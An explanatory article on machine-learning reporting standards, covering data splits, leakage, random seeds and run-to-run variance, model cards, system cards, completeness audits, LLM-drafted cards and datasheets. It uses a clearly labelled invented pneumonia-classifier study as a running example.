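# Reporting standards for machine-learning studies: model cards, data cards, random seeds and repeated runs

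## What a machine-learning study reports, and where chance enters

Machine learning means fitting a computer program, called a model, to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. In an applied study, researchers collect examples (X-ray images, bird recordings, bug reports), fit a model to some of them, and publish a score for how well it does on the rest. Reporting standards are the conventions and documents researchers use to tell readers what data went in, which settings they chose, what the finished model is good for, and how many times they ran the experiment. The number of runs matters because most training programs draw random numbers as they work, so the same team can get a different score on a second attempt with the same data.

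### Training, validation and test data

Researchers usually divide their data into three sets before they start. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. In two of those systems, they assigned 70% of the patients to training, 10% to tuning and 20% to testing.

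On the training set, the program adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers (often millions of them) that turn an image into a prediction, until the predictions match the known diagnoses reasonably well. Researchers use the tuning set, which most machine-learning authors call the validation set, to choose hyperparameters. These are settings picked before training begins, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the weights. Researchers don't use the test set until the end. Medical writers often use "validation" to mean testing a finished model. To avoid confusion, the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a guideline for papers on models that predict diagnosis or prognosis, uses "evaluation" instead.

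A test score means little if information about the test set reaches the model during training. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) call this leakage and report it in 294 papers across 17 fields in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. A common case is splitting data by image instead of by patient, so that X-rays of one person appear in both the training and test sets. Leakage usually inflates the score, and repeating the experiment does not expose it because every repetition contains the same fault.

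The score summarizes the model's answers on the test set. Accuracy is the share of right answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers among the sick and the share among the healthy, which keeps the larger group from dominating. Medical papers also often report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

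### An invented study: classifiers A and B

Take an invented example, in which no patient, image or score is real. A hospital team trains two classifiers to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. A is an established design and B is the team's new one. The test set holds 500 images, 200 with pneumonia and 300 without. The team trains each classifier once, so the study has one run of each, a run being one complete training that yields one score. (For a ready-made model that nobody retrains, a run is one complete evaluation.)

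| | Pneumonia images right (of 200) | Other images right (of 300) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 165 | 257 | 84.1% |
| Classifier B | 169 | 262 | 85.9% |

The team writes that B outperforms A by 1.8 points. In total, B gets nine more images right.

In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) reviewed the classification papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a selective conference on medical image computing. The median test set held 500 images, and the best method's median lead in accuracy over the runner-up was one percentage point. More than 80% of the papers claimed that their new method beat the existing ones.

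### Where chance enters a run

Computers make random choices with a pseudo-random generator, a procedure that turns a starting number, called the random seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. A different seed gives different choices at most of the following points.

| Point in the run | What varies |
|---|---|
| Data split | Which patients land in the training, validation and test sets |
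| Initial weights | The random numbers that fill the model before training starts |
| Order of examples | How the program shuffles the training images and groups them into batches |
| Augmentation | Which random flips, crops or other alterations each training image gets |
| Dropout | Which parts of the model the program switches off at each training step, a guard against memorising the training data |
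| Hyperparameter search | Which settings the search tries, and which of them comes out ahead on the validation set |
| Sampling of a language model's output | Which next word the program draws from the likely candidates |

Neural networks account for most of these entries, but older methods also involve randomness. A random forest, for instance, picks the features it considers at random (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley, 2022). Their review, *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, lists 41 design choices that can lead a study to a false conclusion. Many of these, such as a weak baseline or uneven tuning effort, do not involve random numbers.

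Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much each source of chance in training affects scores. On five tasks in image analysis, language and biology, they ran 200 seeds for each source while holding the others fixed. Resampling the data changed the scores most. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance (a standard measure of spread), about the same as changing the order of examples. Hyperparameter search, which many authors run only once, contributed on average as much variance as the initial weights. So a team that repeats training with fresh initial weights but keeps one data split and one set of hyperparameters has probably measured the smaller part of the variation.

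In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested how much the data split affected a published COVID-19 chest X-ray classifier with an AUC of 0.76. They drew 200 new training and validation samples from the original pool, retrained the model on each, and tested every version on the same 1,972 patients. The AUC averaged 0.71 and ranged from 0.66 to 0.73, always below the published figure. Shenouda and colleagues suspect that the original partition was a lucky one. That is plausible, but they drew the samples with replacement, which repeats some patients and omits others, and the smaller variety of training images could have lowered the scores by itself.

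Chance affects a language model's results even when no training is involved. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the program draws from those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how far the draws stray from the most likely token. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents Arabic-centred models, therefore reports three runs of every benchmark, with only the seed changed. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point, but on one benchmark of only 100 questions, the standard deviation (roughly the typical distance of a run from the average) reached 4.2 points.

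Results can vary between runs even at temperature zero, the setting at which the program always takes the likeliest word. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents, language models that carry out software tasks in many steps, ten times each on 500 software repairs. One agent at temperature zero solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of them, depending on the run. Tiny differences in how the hardware rounds and orders its arithmetic can change a single word, and the rest of the agent's work may then diverge. Variation that remains when code, data and seed are all the same is called nondeterminism. It also arises in training. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) explains that a widely used graphics-processor library gives up exact repeatability for speed, and that no seed controls this behaviour.

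### What would a reader need to know before believing that B is better?

The 500 test images are a sample, and a different 500 would give different scores. For a classifier that is right 85% of the time, the simple statistical model that Bouthillier and colleagues use gives a typical error of about 1.6 points from this source. The typical error is nearly the same for balanced accuracy with 200 sick and 300 healthy patients, and the gap between A and B is only slightly larger, at 1.8 points.

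That comparison is a little unfair to B, because both classifiers were tested on the same images and a blurred X-ray probably makes both more likely to err. A fairer comparison depends on how often they disagree. A got 78 images wrong and B got 69. If they share no errors, they disagree on 147 images, with B right on 78 and A on 69, and the formula of Christodoulou and colleagues gives a probability of about 23% that B is really no better than A. If they share 62 errors, they disagree on only 23 images, with B right on 16 and A on 7, and the probability falls to about 3%. The invented paper gives only totals, so its readers cannot tell how many errors the classifiers share. Real papers rarely report this either, so Christodoulou and colleagues had to estimate it from other datasets. Using those estimates, they found that 86% of the classification papers they could assess had a probability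 above 5% that the winning method was no better than the runner-up.

All of this treats A and B as finished models and ignores how the results might change if the team trained them again, which can be the larger source of uncertainty. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the researchers reran one training recipe with new seeds and tested each resulting model on a fixed benchmark of 1,000 questions. The variation between training runs was roughly twice the error from the choice of questions. The researchers write that their earlier comparisons had reported differences too small for their measurements to resolve.

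A sceptical reader of the X-ray study would therefore ask for several more runs of each classifier and for the number of images on which the two disagree. They would also ask whether the team spent as much effort tuning A as tuning B, whether any patient appears in both the training and test data, and whether the team trained B several times and reported the best result. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for engineering students, Krishnamachari (2026) observes that a bare claim of improvement is equally consistent with a real gain, a lucky seed and an unrealistic test. Krishnamachari recommends ten seeds as a practical minimum.

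### Rerunning a study, repeating it and using it elsewhere

To get exactly 85.9% again, an outsider needs access to the team's code, the images, the list of which image went into which set, the hyperparameters, the seeds, and usually the software versions and type of graphics processor. Colliot, Thibeau-Sutre and Burgos (2022), in *Reproducibility in machine learning for medical imaging*, call this exact reproducibility and value it mainly because it helps reveal errors, including leakage. It is not evidence that B is better, because if seed 7 gave the team a lucky result, anyone who repeats the run exactly will get the same lucky result.

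To test whether another run would give the same answer, researchers need to vary the seeds rather than fix them, and preferably vary the data split too. They can then check whether B still performs better and report the spread of results across runs. Colliot and colleagues would count a repetition as successful if its result falls within the error margin reported in the original study, so that study has to report one.

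Repeating a training run with more random seeds cannot show a doctor at another hospital whether the result holds for their own data. Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia model on pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34% of the Mount Sinai images and about 1% of the NIH images, and the researchers showed that ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data. Neural networks could also identify the hospital from the image almost every time. Model cards and data cards are for readers in the doctor's position. A model card is a short structured document on a trained model's uses, data, performance and limits, and a data card is the equivalent for a dataset. A data card with the pneumonia rate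 at each hospital would have given the doctor good reason to suspect that the model would do worse elsewhere, though only a test on local patients could confirm it.

In health research, at least, the division into these questions goes back to *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues, 2019), which distinguishes technical, statistical and conceptual replicability. Researchers disagree about how far one kind depends on another. *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (2026) treats technical replicability as a prerequisite for testing the other two. Colliot and colleagues hold that a sufficiently detailed paper is in theory enough for a test under new conditions, but they concede that without the original code nobody can be sure whether a failure comes from the idea or the new implementation. In practice, this concession seems a more useful guide than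 the theoretical claim.

### Reproduction, checklists, guidelines and audits

A reproduction obtains a paper's reported result again, either from the original code and data or from the paper's description alone. Usage varies. The Association for Computing Machinery uses "reproducibility" when a new team works with the original materials and "replicability" when it builds its own. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) adopts these definitions. Colliot and colleagues use the two words as synonyms. Gundersen and colleagues require only that the new attempt reach the same conclusion, even if the numbers differ.

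A checklist is a list of questions that authors answer and submit with their paper. Many machine-learning conferences require one. A reporting guideline is a published list of the items that a given kind of study should report. It may take the form of a checklist, but its developers must also follow an explicit method, according to the definition in *What is a reporting guideline?* by the EQUATOR Network, which promotes good reporting in health research. The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, for example, was developed through literature reviews and consensus exercises.

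In a reporting audit, researchers count how many papers in a sample give each detail on a list. McDermott and colleagues did this for more than 300 papers in health and other branches of machine learning, and *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) covers papers on programs that predict where software will fail. Such an audit measures only disclosure, so a paper may contain every item on the list and still describe a result that nobody can reproduce.

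## Model cards

A hospital that wants to use another team's pneumonia classifier needs to know what the developers built it for, which patients they tested it on and where it fails. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed putting this information in a standard one- or two-page record that accompanies the model. They were reacting to commercial systems whose faults came to light only after release. Joy Buolamwini had found that commercial face recognition failed to detect her face, and her later research with others showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Any documentation that came with these systems gave buyers little warning. Mitchell and colleagues compare the card to datasheets for electronic components and to the original TRIPOD statement in medicine.

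### The nine parts of a card

Authors may adapt the list to their model, but the proposal has nine parts.

| Part | What the author writes | What a reader can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, training method, licence, contact address | Whether this is the version a paper tested, and whether the licence permits the planned use |
| Intended use | Tasks and users the developers had in mind, and uses they advise against | Whether the reader's own use is among them |
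| Factors | Groups, instruments and surroundings likely to change performance, and which of these the author tested | Which conditions at the reader's own site remain untested |
| Metrics | The scores and the reasons for choosing them, the decision threshold, the method of estimating uncertainty | Whether the score counts the errors that matter locally, and how much weight a small difference can bear |
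| Evaluation data | The test datasets, why the author chose them, how the author processed them | Whether the test cases resemble the reader's own |
| Training data | The same for the training set, or at least the mix of groups in it | Which groups the model has seen little of |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Whether the model is good enough for a particular group |
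| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, bearing on health or safety, foreseeable harms and steps against them | Whether the planned use needs safeguards or outside review |
| Caveats and recommendations | Groups missing from the test, further tests the author advises | What to test locally before relying on the model |

The idea for the intended-use entry comes from warning labels on food and toys. A developer might state that a plant classifier covers only the Pacific Northwest, or that an image model works only on black-and-white pictures. The developers of the invented classifier B could write that they built it for chest X-rays of adults at their own hospital and that nobody has tested it on children.

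Authors use the factors section of a model card to list the conditions they expect to affect performance, then the ones they tested. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. They expected age, gender, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity to matter, but could test only age group and gender because no public dataset of smiles had labels for the rest. Readers can therefore see that the model's performance on dark skin is unknown.

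The metrics entry needs more than one number, because a single score can hide which kind of error a model makes. For a yes-or-no classifier, Mitchell and colleagues recommend four error rates. B missed 31 of the 200 pneumonia images, a false negative rate of 15.5%, and raised false alarms on 38 of the 300 others, a false positive rate of 12.7%. The other two rates are the shares of the classifier's positive and negative results that are wrong. Of B's 207 alarms, 38 were false, a false discovery rate of 18.4%. Of the 293 images it labeled negative, 31 showed pneumonia, a false omission rate of 10.6%. A doctor deciding whether to trust one alarm needs the false discovery rate, while a manager worried about missed cases needs the false negative rate. All four rates change with the decision threshold, the output value above which the program calls an image positive, so authors should report and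 explain the threshold.

The false discovery rate also depends on how common the disease is, which readers can find in the entry on evaluation data. Pneumonia appears in 40% of B's test images. If a classifier with the same false negative and false positive rates were used in a clinic where 5% of patients have pneumonia, about 74% of its alarms would be false.

Mitchell and colleagues would like as much detail on training data as on evaluation data, but accept that a company may be unable to give it. Their second sample card covers a commercial model that rates how toxic an online comment is. Its training-data entry is brief: the data are proprietary and include comments from forums such as Wikipedia's, which crowd workers labelled. A full account of a dataset belongs in a data card or datasheet, which the model card can link to.

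### Results for each group

A model card's quantitative analyses should include a disaggregated evaluation, which reports performance separately for each relevant group or condition. For example, if a hospital took 400 of its 500 test images with a fixed machine and 100 with a portable one at the bedside, the card should give separate results for each machine.

| Classifier B | Pneumonia images right | Other images right | Balanced accuracy |
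|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed machine | 139 of 150 (92.7%) | 226 of 250 (90.4%) | 91.5% |
| Portable machine | 30 of 50 (60.0%) | 36 of 50 (72.0%) | 66.0% |
| All images | 169 of 200 (84.5%) | 262 of 300 (87.3%) | 85.9% |

The overall score is the same 85.9% as before, and a reader can't tell from it that B misses 20 of the 50 pneumonia cases on portable images. Portable X-rays are taken at the bedside, mostly for patients too ill to go to the X-ray room, so a hospital that saw only the overall score might rely on B for the patients on whom it does worst.

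Small groups give uncertain results. With 50 images, the 95% confidence interval around that 60% runs from about 46% to 74%. The method used to calculate a 95% interval produces a range containing the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The interval for the fixed machine runs from about 88% to 97%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance in which images were chosen. Combining factors, which Mitchell and colleagues call an intersectional analysis, makes the groups smaller and the uncertainty larger. If 20 of the 50 portable pneumonia images came from patients over 75, and B got 8 of them right, the interval around that 40% would run from about 19% to 61%. Mitchell and colleagues therefore ask for confidence intervals where possible.

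"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two sample cards, and both revealed weaknesses by reporting results separately for different groups or identity terms. The smile detector had a much higher false discovery rate for older men than for other groups, meaning that a larger share of the older men it labelled as smiling were not. The card for the toxicity model compared two versions on artificial sentences that differed only in the identity term, such as "gay" or "lesbian". Version 1 did badly on several of these terms, while version 5 treated them more equitably. Anyone who read the card for the wrong version would draw the wrong conclusion, so developers need to update the card with every release.

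### Where run-to-run variation belongs

The original metrics section includes a prompt on uncertainty and variability. Authors should name their measure, such as a standard deviation or a confidence interval, and explain how they got it. Mitchell and colleagues give "average of 5 runs" as one example. If the invented team had trained B five times, the entry might read: "We trained the model five times, using different seeds on one fixed data split. Balanced accuracy averaged 84.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The released model is from the run that scored 85.9%."

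The last clause of that entry matters because a model card describes one finished model, while the spread across runs describes the training procedure that produced it. A hospital that downloads B uses only one of the five trained models, so it mainly needs the uncertainty that comes from the test images. But if the team released the run with the best test score of the five, 85.9% is probably too high, and only an entry like this one would reveal that. A researcher who plans to retrain B, or to claim that a new method beats it, needs the mean and the spread. The sample card for the smile detector includes intervals from bootstrap resampling, in which a program redraws the data at random many times and recalculates the score, but it has no entry for repeated training.

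The entry for variation is blank in most model cards. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) examined 48 cards from Hugging Face, a company that runs the largest public site for sharing models. The researchers started from the 1,000 most popular of 944,178 models and kept English-language cards with at least 1,000 words of description, one per organization. A language model sorted the text of each card under the headings of the 2018 proposal, and the researchers corrected the result by hand. The entry for variation was blank in 34 of the 48 cards, or 71%. These were unusually long cards for very popular models, so the share of blank entries is probably higher among other cards. A filled entry doesn't always mean that the model was trained repeatedly, since an interval from a single run also counts.

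### The Hugging Face template and developers' system cards

Each model on Hugging Face has a repository, a folder that holds its files and their history. The site displays one of these files, README.md, as the model card. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the file opens with a header in YAML, a machine-readable format of labelled lines, and continues in ordinary prose. The header of CamemBERT, a French language model, lists the language as French, the licence as MIT and the dataset as OSCAR. Visitors can filter the site's models by such labels. Authors can also put test results in the header, where software can collect them without interpreting prose.

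Hugging Face offers a template for the prose of a model card, with sections on uses, limitations, training and evaluation. It also covers environmental impact and instructions for getting started, which the 2018 proposal lacks. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* divides the writing among three roles: a developer who ran the training, someone who can analyse the model's effects on society (such as a lawyer or an ethicist), and an organizer who knows the whole project. One person may fill all three. According to Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*, authors may publish a model without a card and may leave out any section.

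An earlier template, in *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021), includes more of the information needed to repeat a study. Its reproducibility section has entries for software versions, learning rate and number of training steps. The template also covers the hyperparameter search, including the range of values, the number of trials and the rule for choosing the final values. Bouthillier and colleagues found that this search added about as much variance as the initial weights, so these details would help a reader judge how reliable a score is.

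Large commercial developers publish much longer documents, often called system cards, for their main models. These cover the product people use, including the safeguards around the model, and focus on tests for dangerous abilities and behaviour. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compares such documents from five companies. OpenAI's, for GPT-5, had the most extensive safety tests, including some by outside organizations that tried to provoke harmful behaviour. Anthropic's, for Claude 4.5, was the most detailed about the whole system and also covered the model's possible welfare. Mamirov and colleagues also had three language models grade the public documentation of 50 models against a weighted list. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, and most providers scored less than 60%. Safety evaluation and critical risks account for 45% of the score. The list has no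 entry for error bars or repeated runs, so a developer could get full marks without showing readers whether its model's lead over a rival's is noise.

### How complete the cards are

Most of the evidence on how completely model cards are filled in comes from Hugging Face, and the results depend heavily on which models researchers sample and what they count as a filled section.

The share of models with any card has grown. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, found 32,111 cards among the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022, or 43%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports cards for 67% of about two million models. Half of those cards had 238 words or fewer, and the shortest had 11 characters. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance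 of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined only the 500 models with the most downloads in January 2026 and found that 498 (99.6%) had a card in some form. Someone who picks a popular model can therefore expect to find a card, but this figure doesn't measure what the card contains.

Liang and colleagues searched the 32,111 cards for keywords typical of each section, such as mentions of CO2 for environmental impact. They found training sections in 74.3% of cards, limitations in 17.4%, evaluation in 15.4% and environmental impact in 2.0%. Automatic training tools had written about 85% of the environmental impact sections. Cards for the 100 most downloaded models included evaluation and limitations more often, at 47% and 39%. Only about 27% of the evaluation sections reported results, usually as scores for the whole test set with no breakdown by group. These figures are now four years old,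 and a keyword search can miss information in an unexpected place.

*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) checked whether the sections of 378 cards had content that matched their titles. On average, 17% of the expected sections had suitable content, 9% had a heading with nothing under it, and 2% had content that didn't match the heading. Most of the rest were missing.

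Mamirov and colleagues got much higher figures from 100 cards, in which they graded each of 11 topics as detailed, mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards at least mentioned the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, and about 60% mentioned bias or uses to avoid. Practice may have improved since 2022, but these percentages include passing mentions, and a sample of 100 chosen to span many kinds of model probably contains fewer abandoned uploads than the whole site. The cards were also hard to compare because they used 947 different section titles between them, and information on how to use the model appeared under 97 of these.

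The 48 long cards that Toma and colleagues studied all described the type of model and its main uses. Results for individual factors were missing from 29% of them, the preparation of the test data from 75%, and results for combinations of factors from 92%. Decision thresholds were missing from 94%, which is partly excusable because a program that generates text or pictures may not have one. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) found a similar imbalance when they compared ten cards with 43 requirements, most of them from guidelines on ethical AI. All ten cards covered the quality of the data, training and results, but none explained which factors affect the model's accuracy, although five came from a pool that earlier researchers had praised.

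Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested how much of this information a program can extract. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of a model's components, such as its datasets, licence and source code. They used an existing tool to generate inventories for 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. On average, the inventories earned 19.5% of the marks available for model-card information. Of the inventories, 39% included a dataset, 25% included hyperparameters and 17% included technical limitations, but only 0.22% had a description with any real content. Some other results look like faults of the tool, since none of the inventories has an entry for intended use or metrics, yet all 48 cards in the study by Toma and colleagues described intended uses. The figures are therefore better evidence of what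 software can currently extract than of what authors wrote.

Popular models tend to have longer cards. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the most downloaded tenth of 66,909 models with the least downloaded 80%. The median card had 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the other, and popular models' cards also had more code examples and more links to papers. All these differences were statistically small, meaning the two groups overlapped a great deal. The groups differed negligibly in whether the header contained test results. Chae and colleagues counted words related to safety and governance in the cards of the top 500 models and found no relation between the count and the number of downloads. The count did vary by developer, with more such words in the cards of Meta's and Google's models than in those of Alibaba's Qwen models.

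A correlation between good model cards and downloads would not show that the cards attract users, since well-funded teams may produce both better models and better cards. Liang and colleagues therefore ran an experiment. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. They then compared the change in downloads with that of 92 similar models. In one batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 48%). In the other batch of 26, they rose by about 2%, the same as in the comparison group, though the American Thanksgiving holiday fell in the weeks after this batch and may have masked an effect. Because only one of the two batches showed a clear increase, the experiment is weak evidence that authors gain much from writing detailed cards.

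### Who checks a card?

Usually nobody checks whether a model card is accurate. The journal *Nature* asks its authors about model cards, but Liang and colleagues point out that cards on model-sharing sites are not peer reviewed. Mitchell and colleagues recognized from the start that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its creators, and they doubted that any standard could soon be strict enough to prevent misleading cards. They suggested adding outside audits and adversarial testing.

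A model card can mislead even if every statement in it is true. The team behind B could choose patient sex as the only factor, report equally good results for men and women, and never mention the portable machine. Studies of completeness would still rate the card highly because every part was filled in. They record whether a card covers a subject, but rarely check whether its statements are true or its choice of groups is sensible.

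Even completed sections are often too vague to check. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) reports this for cards from companies and from GitHub, a site for sharing code, although these cards covered more of the 2018 proposal than cards on Hugging Face did. Many of them had a passage on ethics that did not make clear what the actual problem was. Chae and colleagues found the same vagueness in 2026. Authors warn that a model may produce harmful content but do not describe how they tested it or under what conditions it failed, so nobody can repeat the test.

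Mamirov and colleagues attribute gaps in documentation to developers' incentives. Documentation takes staff time, and details about data or training may help competitors. Users and regulators have no practical way to catch an omission, so a developer who leaves something out faces few consequences.

### Stricter templates and cards drafted by language models

One remedy is to standardise the fields in a model card. Mamirov and colleagues propose a core of 20 to 30 fields for every high-impact model, including the exact names of the benchmarks, in a format that software can read and compare. Chae and colleagues designed a safety card for models whose weights anyone can download. It records which earlier models or machine-written data shaped the new one, how the developers trained it to behave safely, and the results of testing that behaviour. Fixed fields would make omissions easier to notice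 and cards easier to compare, but the entries could still be false. A core list would help readers judge whether a result was due to chance only if it included the number of runs.

Language models could take over some of the work, and Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* already offers a tool that lets a coding agent prepare the card. The easiest task is to tidy up an existing card. Toma and colleagues had a Gemini model rearrange their 48 cards under standard headings. The median card kept about 94% of its pieces of information, but the worst kept only 48%. The model added or misread something in 10% of the subsections, most often in those on intended users and ethical considerations. It tended to supply long lists of intended users whom the original authors had not named, and it often copied the template's description of the ethical considerations section into the card.

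Writing a card from scratch is harder. Toma and colleagues removed the existing cards and had a newer Gemini model write new ones from the rest of each repository and any accompanying paper. A jury of language models, including the one that wrote the cards, found no errors in 26 of the 48 new cards and typically one faulty subsection in each of the others. Most of the faulty passages did not match the sources they cited, giving wrong dataset sizes or learning rates, for example. The researchers did not check the jury's verdicts against the files, so the true error rate is uncertain.

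The entry for run-to-run variation was blank on 23 of the generated cards, compared with 34 of the originals, which suggests that some teams had described the uncertainty of their results in the paper but not on the card. Other entries were less complete on the generated cards. For example, 17 of them omitted the names of the training datasets, compared with only 3 of the originals.

The largest test so far is *MetaGAI* (2026), by Zhang, Li and colleagues, with 2,541 reference cards for models and datasets, each compiled from a paper, its code and its Hugging Face page. The language models being tested had to write their cards from the paper alone. The best, a Qwen model, scored 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness to the source on model cards but left out 21% of the fields in the reference cards. Giving it the code and web page as well barely improved its cards, so the researchers attributed the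 omissions to its difficulty in finding scattered details in long documents. On average, the models filled more than 70% of the fields for basic details and performance, but fewer than half of those for ethical considerations. The Qwen model's lead deserves some caution, because the researchers also used it to find the evidence for the reference cards, and a larger Qwen model was one of the three judges.

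Zhang and colleagues recommend treating such cards as drafts for a person to check. The best person to check them is probably whoever trained the model, since a wrong learning rate or dataset size can look plausible to anyone else.

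## Data cards and datasheets

A model card can link to four main kinds of dataset document. A datasheet is a long list of questions with written answers. A data card covers similar topics in short blocks, for readers who may not be specialists. A data statement is for language data and describes the people who spoke, wrote or labelled it. A Croissant file describes the dataset in a format that software can read. A dataset may have several of these documents, though many datasets have none.

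### The seven stages of a datasheet

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) takes the idea of a datasheet from electronics, where manufacturers publish test results and recommended uses for every component. It groups its questions for dataset creators by stage of the dataset's life. Under motivation, creators explain why they made the dataset, who they are and who paid for it.

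The composition section has the most questions. Creators state what one instance (a single entry, such as an image) represents, how many instances there are, and whether they are a sample from a larger set. They also report missing information, errors, redundancies, links between instances, and any recommended data split and the reasons for it. If the data concern people, creators list the groups the dataset identifies and state whether anyone could use the data to identify individuals.

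In the collection section, a dataset's creators describe the instruments, the period, the sampling method and how much the data collectors were paid. They also state whether an ethics board reviewed the project and whether the people in the data knew about the collection, consented to it and could later withdraw. The section on preprocessing, cleaning and labelling covers every change to the raw data, because some changes rule out later uses. For example, if the creators reduce a text to an unordered list of its words, researchers cannot use that list to study word order.

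The uses stage covers what people have already done with the dataset and which tasks it is unsuitable for. Distribution covers access and licences. Maintenance covers who corrects errors and what happens to old versions.

Gebru and colleagues want creators to read all the questions before collecting any data and to answer each group of questions when they reach the stage it covers. An X-ray team that read the question about links between instances before collecting images would have been reminded to record which patient each image shows. Gebru and colleagues word the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, and they oppose automating the answers because they want creators to reflect on their choices. They also warn that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

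The researchers refined the datasheet questions over about a year, first by writing datasheets for two well-known datasets, then by testing the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when they were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones. This process showed which questions people will answer, but it did not test whether datasheets lead anyone to choose better data.

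A general list can miss details that matter in a particular field. For language data, Gebru and colleagues point to the data statements that Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018, which can record labellers' native language and social background. This information matters if, for instance, people from different backgrounds disagree about which comments are rude.

### Data cards for mixed readers

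*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes a shorter document, designed at Google for readers including engineers, product managers, lawyers and policy staff. Over 24 months, the researchers helped 12 teams write 22 cards and merged the recurring questions into a template with 31 themes. Most also appear in datasheets, but others reflect a company's needs, such as how long it keeps the data, how labellers settle disagreements and which technical terms a reader has to know. The researchers then surveyed 191 people to learn which themes matter most in which jobs.

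Each theme has questions at three depths, which Pushkarna and colleagues named after optical instruments. Telescope questions give an overview and suit almost any dataset. One example is whether the data include sensitive facts about people, and what kinds. Periscope questions cover details of the particular dataset, such as whether the team collected each of those facts on purpose. Microscope questions concern why the team included the facts and how they might affect later use. Telescope answers are the easiest to write and work well as search labels, but they help least with a decision. Teams found microscope answers the hardest because they had to explain choices that nobody had written down. Answers become more detailed from left to right across the page, so a reader in a hurry can stop early.

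Teams can also look for questions missing from a data card by following one subject, such as consent, through the dataset's life. Pushkarna and colleagues call their guide for this OFTEn, which stands for origins, factuals, transformations, experience and a single example (n=1).

Pushkarna and colleagues observed that many teams copied a finished card for a similar dataset, including its errors, instead of starting from the blank template. Teams also wrote "N/A" when they were unsure of an answer, so readers couldn't tell whether the answer was unknown or the question was irrelevant. At first, two reviewers commented on each card, but their comments were too vague to act on. Reviewers gave more practical advice after they were asked to rate each card on accountability, usefulness, quality, consequences of use, and risks, with evidence and a next step for each rating.

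One card described 100,000 boxes drawn around people in 30,000 photographs, with labels for perceived gender and age. Nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown", and reviewers could not tell whether that was acceptable. In discussion, the cause turned out to be that many people appeared very small, with 30% of the boxes covering less than 1% of the image. The team then added a section on box sizes. The example shows how a card can reveal a weakness, but it comes from the cards' designers and from inside one company. The designers leave measuring the cards' value quantitatively to future work.

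### A data card for the X-ray study

The invented X-ray team could fill in a short card like this one.

| Entry | The team's answer |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Training and testing classifiers that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays of adults |
| Source | One hospital, 2021 to 2024 |
| Size | 5,000 images of 2,600 patients: 1,400 patients with one image each and 1,200 with three |
| Pneumonia | 1,500 of 4,000 images from the fixed machine and 500 of 1,000 from the portable one |
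| Labels | One radiologist per image; no second reading |
| Preprocessing | Brightness adjusted with the average of all 5,000 images |
| Split | Random, by image: 4,000 training, 500 validation, 500 test |
| Duplicates | Not checked |
| Consent and access | Ethics board waived individual consent for research inside the hospital; no sharing outside it |
| Unsuitable uses | Children; other hospitals without a local test |

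The entries for size and split reveal a serious fault only when read together. Patients with three images supply 3,600 of the 5,000 images, or 72%, so about 360 of the 500 test images should be theirs. For each of these test images, the patient's other two images each had an 80% chance of landing in the training set, so the chance that at least one did is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. About 346 of the 500 test images, or 69%, therefore show a patient who also appears in the training set.

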